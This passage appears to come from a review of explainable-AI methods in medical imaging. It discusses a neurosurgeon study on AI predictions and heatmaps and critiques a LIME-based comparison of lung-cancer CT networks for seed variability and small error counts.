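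Another of the eight studies measured decisions directly, though with a gradient-based heatmap instead of LIME. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last conditions would have made the heatmap seem responsible for a gain that came almost entirely from the prediction.

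Researchers who use LIME to audit models may base their conclusions on explanations they have not checked. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, trained three different networks to detect lung cancer in CT scans. The networks' predictions correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach the same answers through different visual reasoning.

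That may be true, but LIME's maps of a single network also vary with the random seed, and each map here used only 1,000 samples. Running LIME twice on the same network with different seeds would show how high the correlation can be when the network does not change. They also report that the maps highlighted areas outside the lungs whenever a network was wrong. The most accurate network made only about two mistakes on about 120 test scans, which is a reason to inspect more errors before relying on the pattern.
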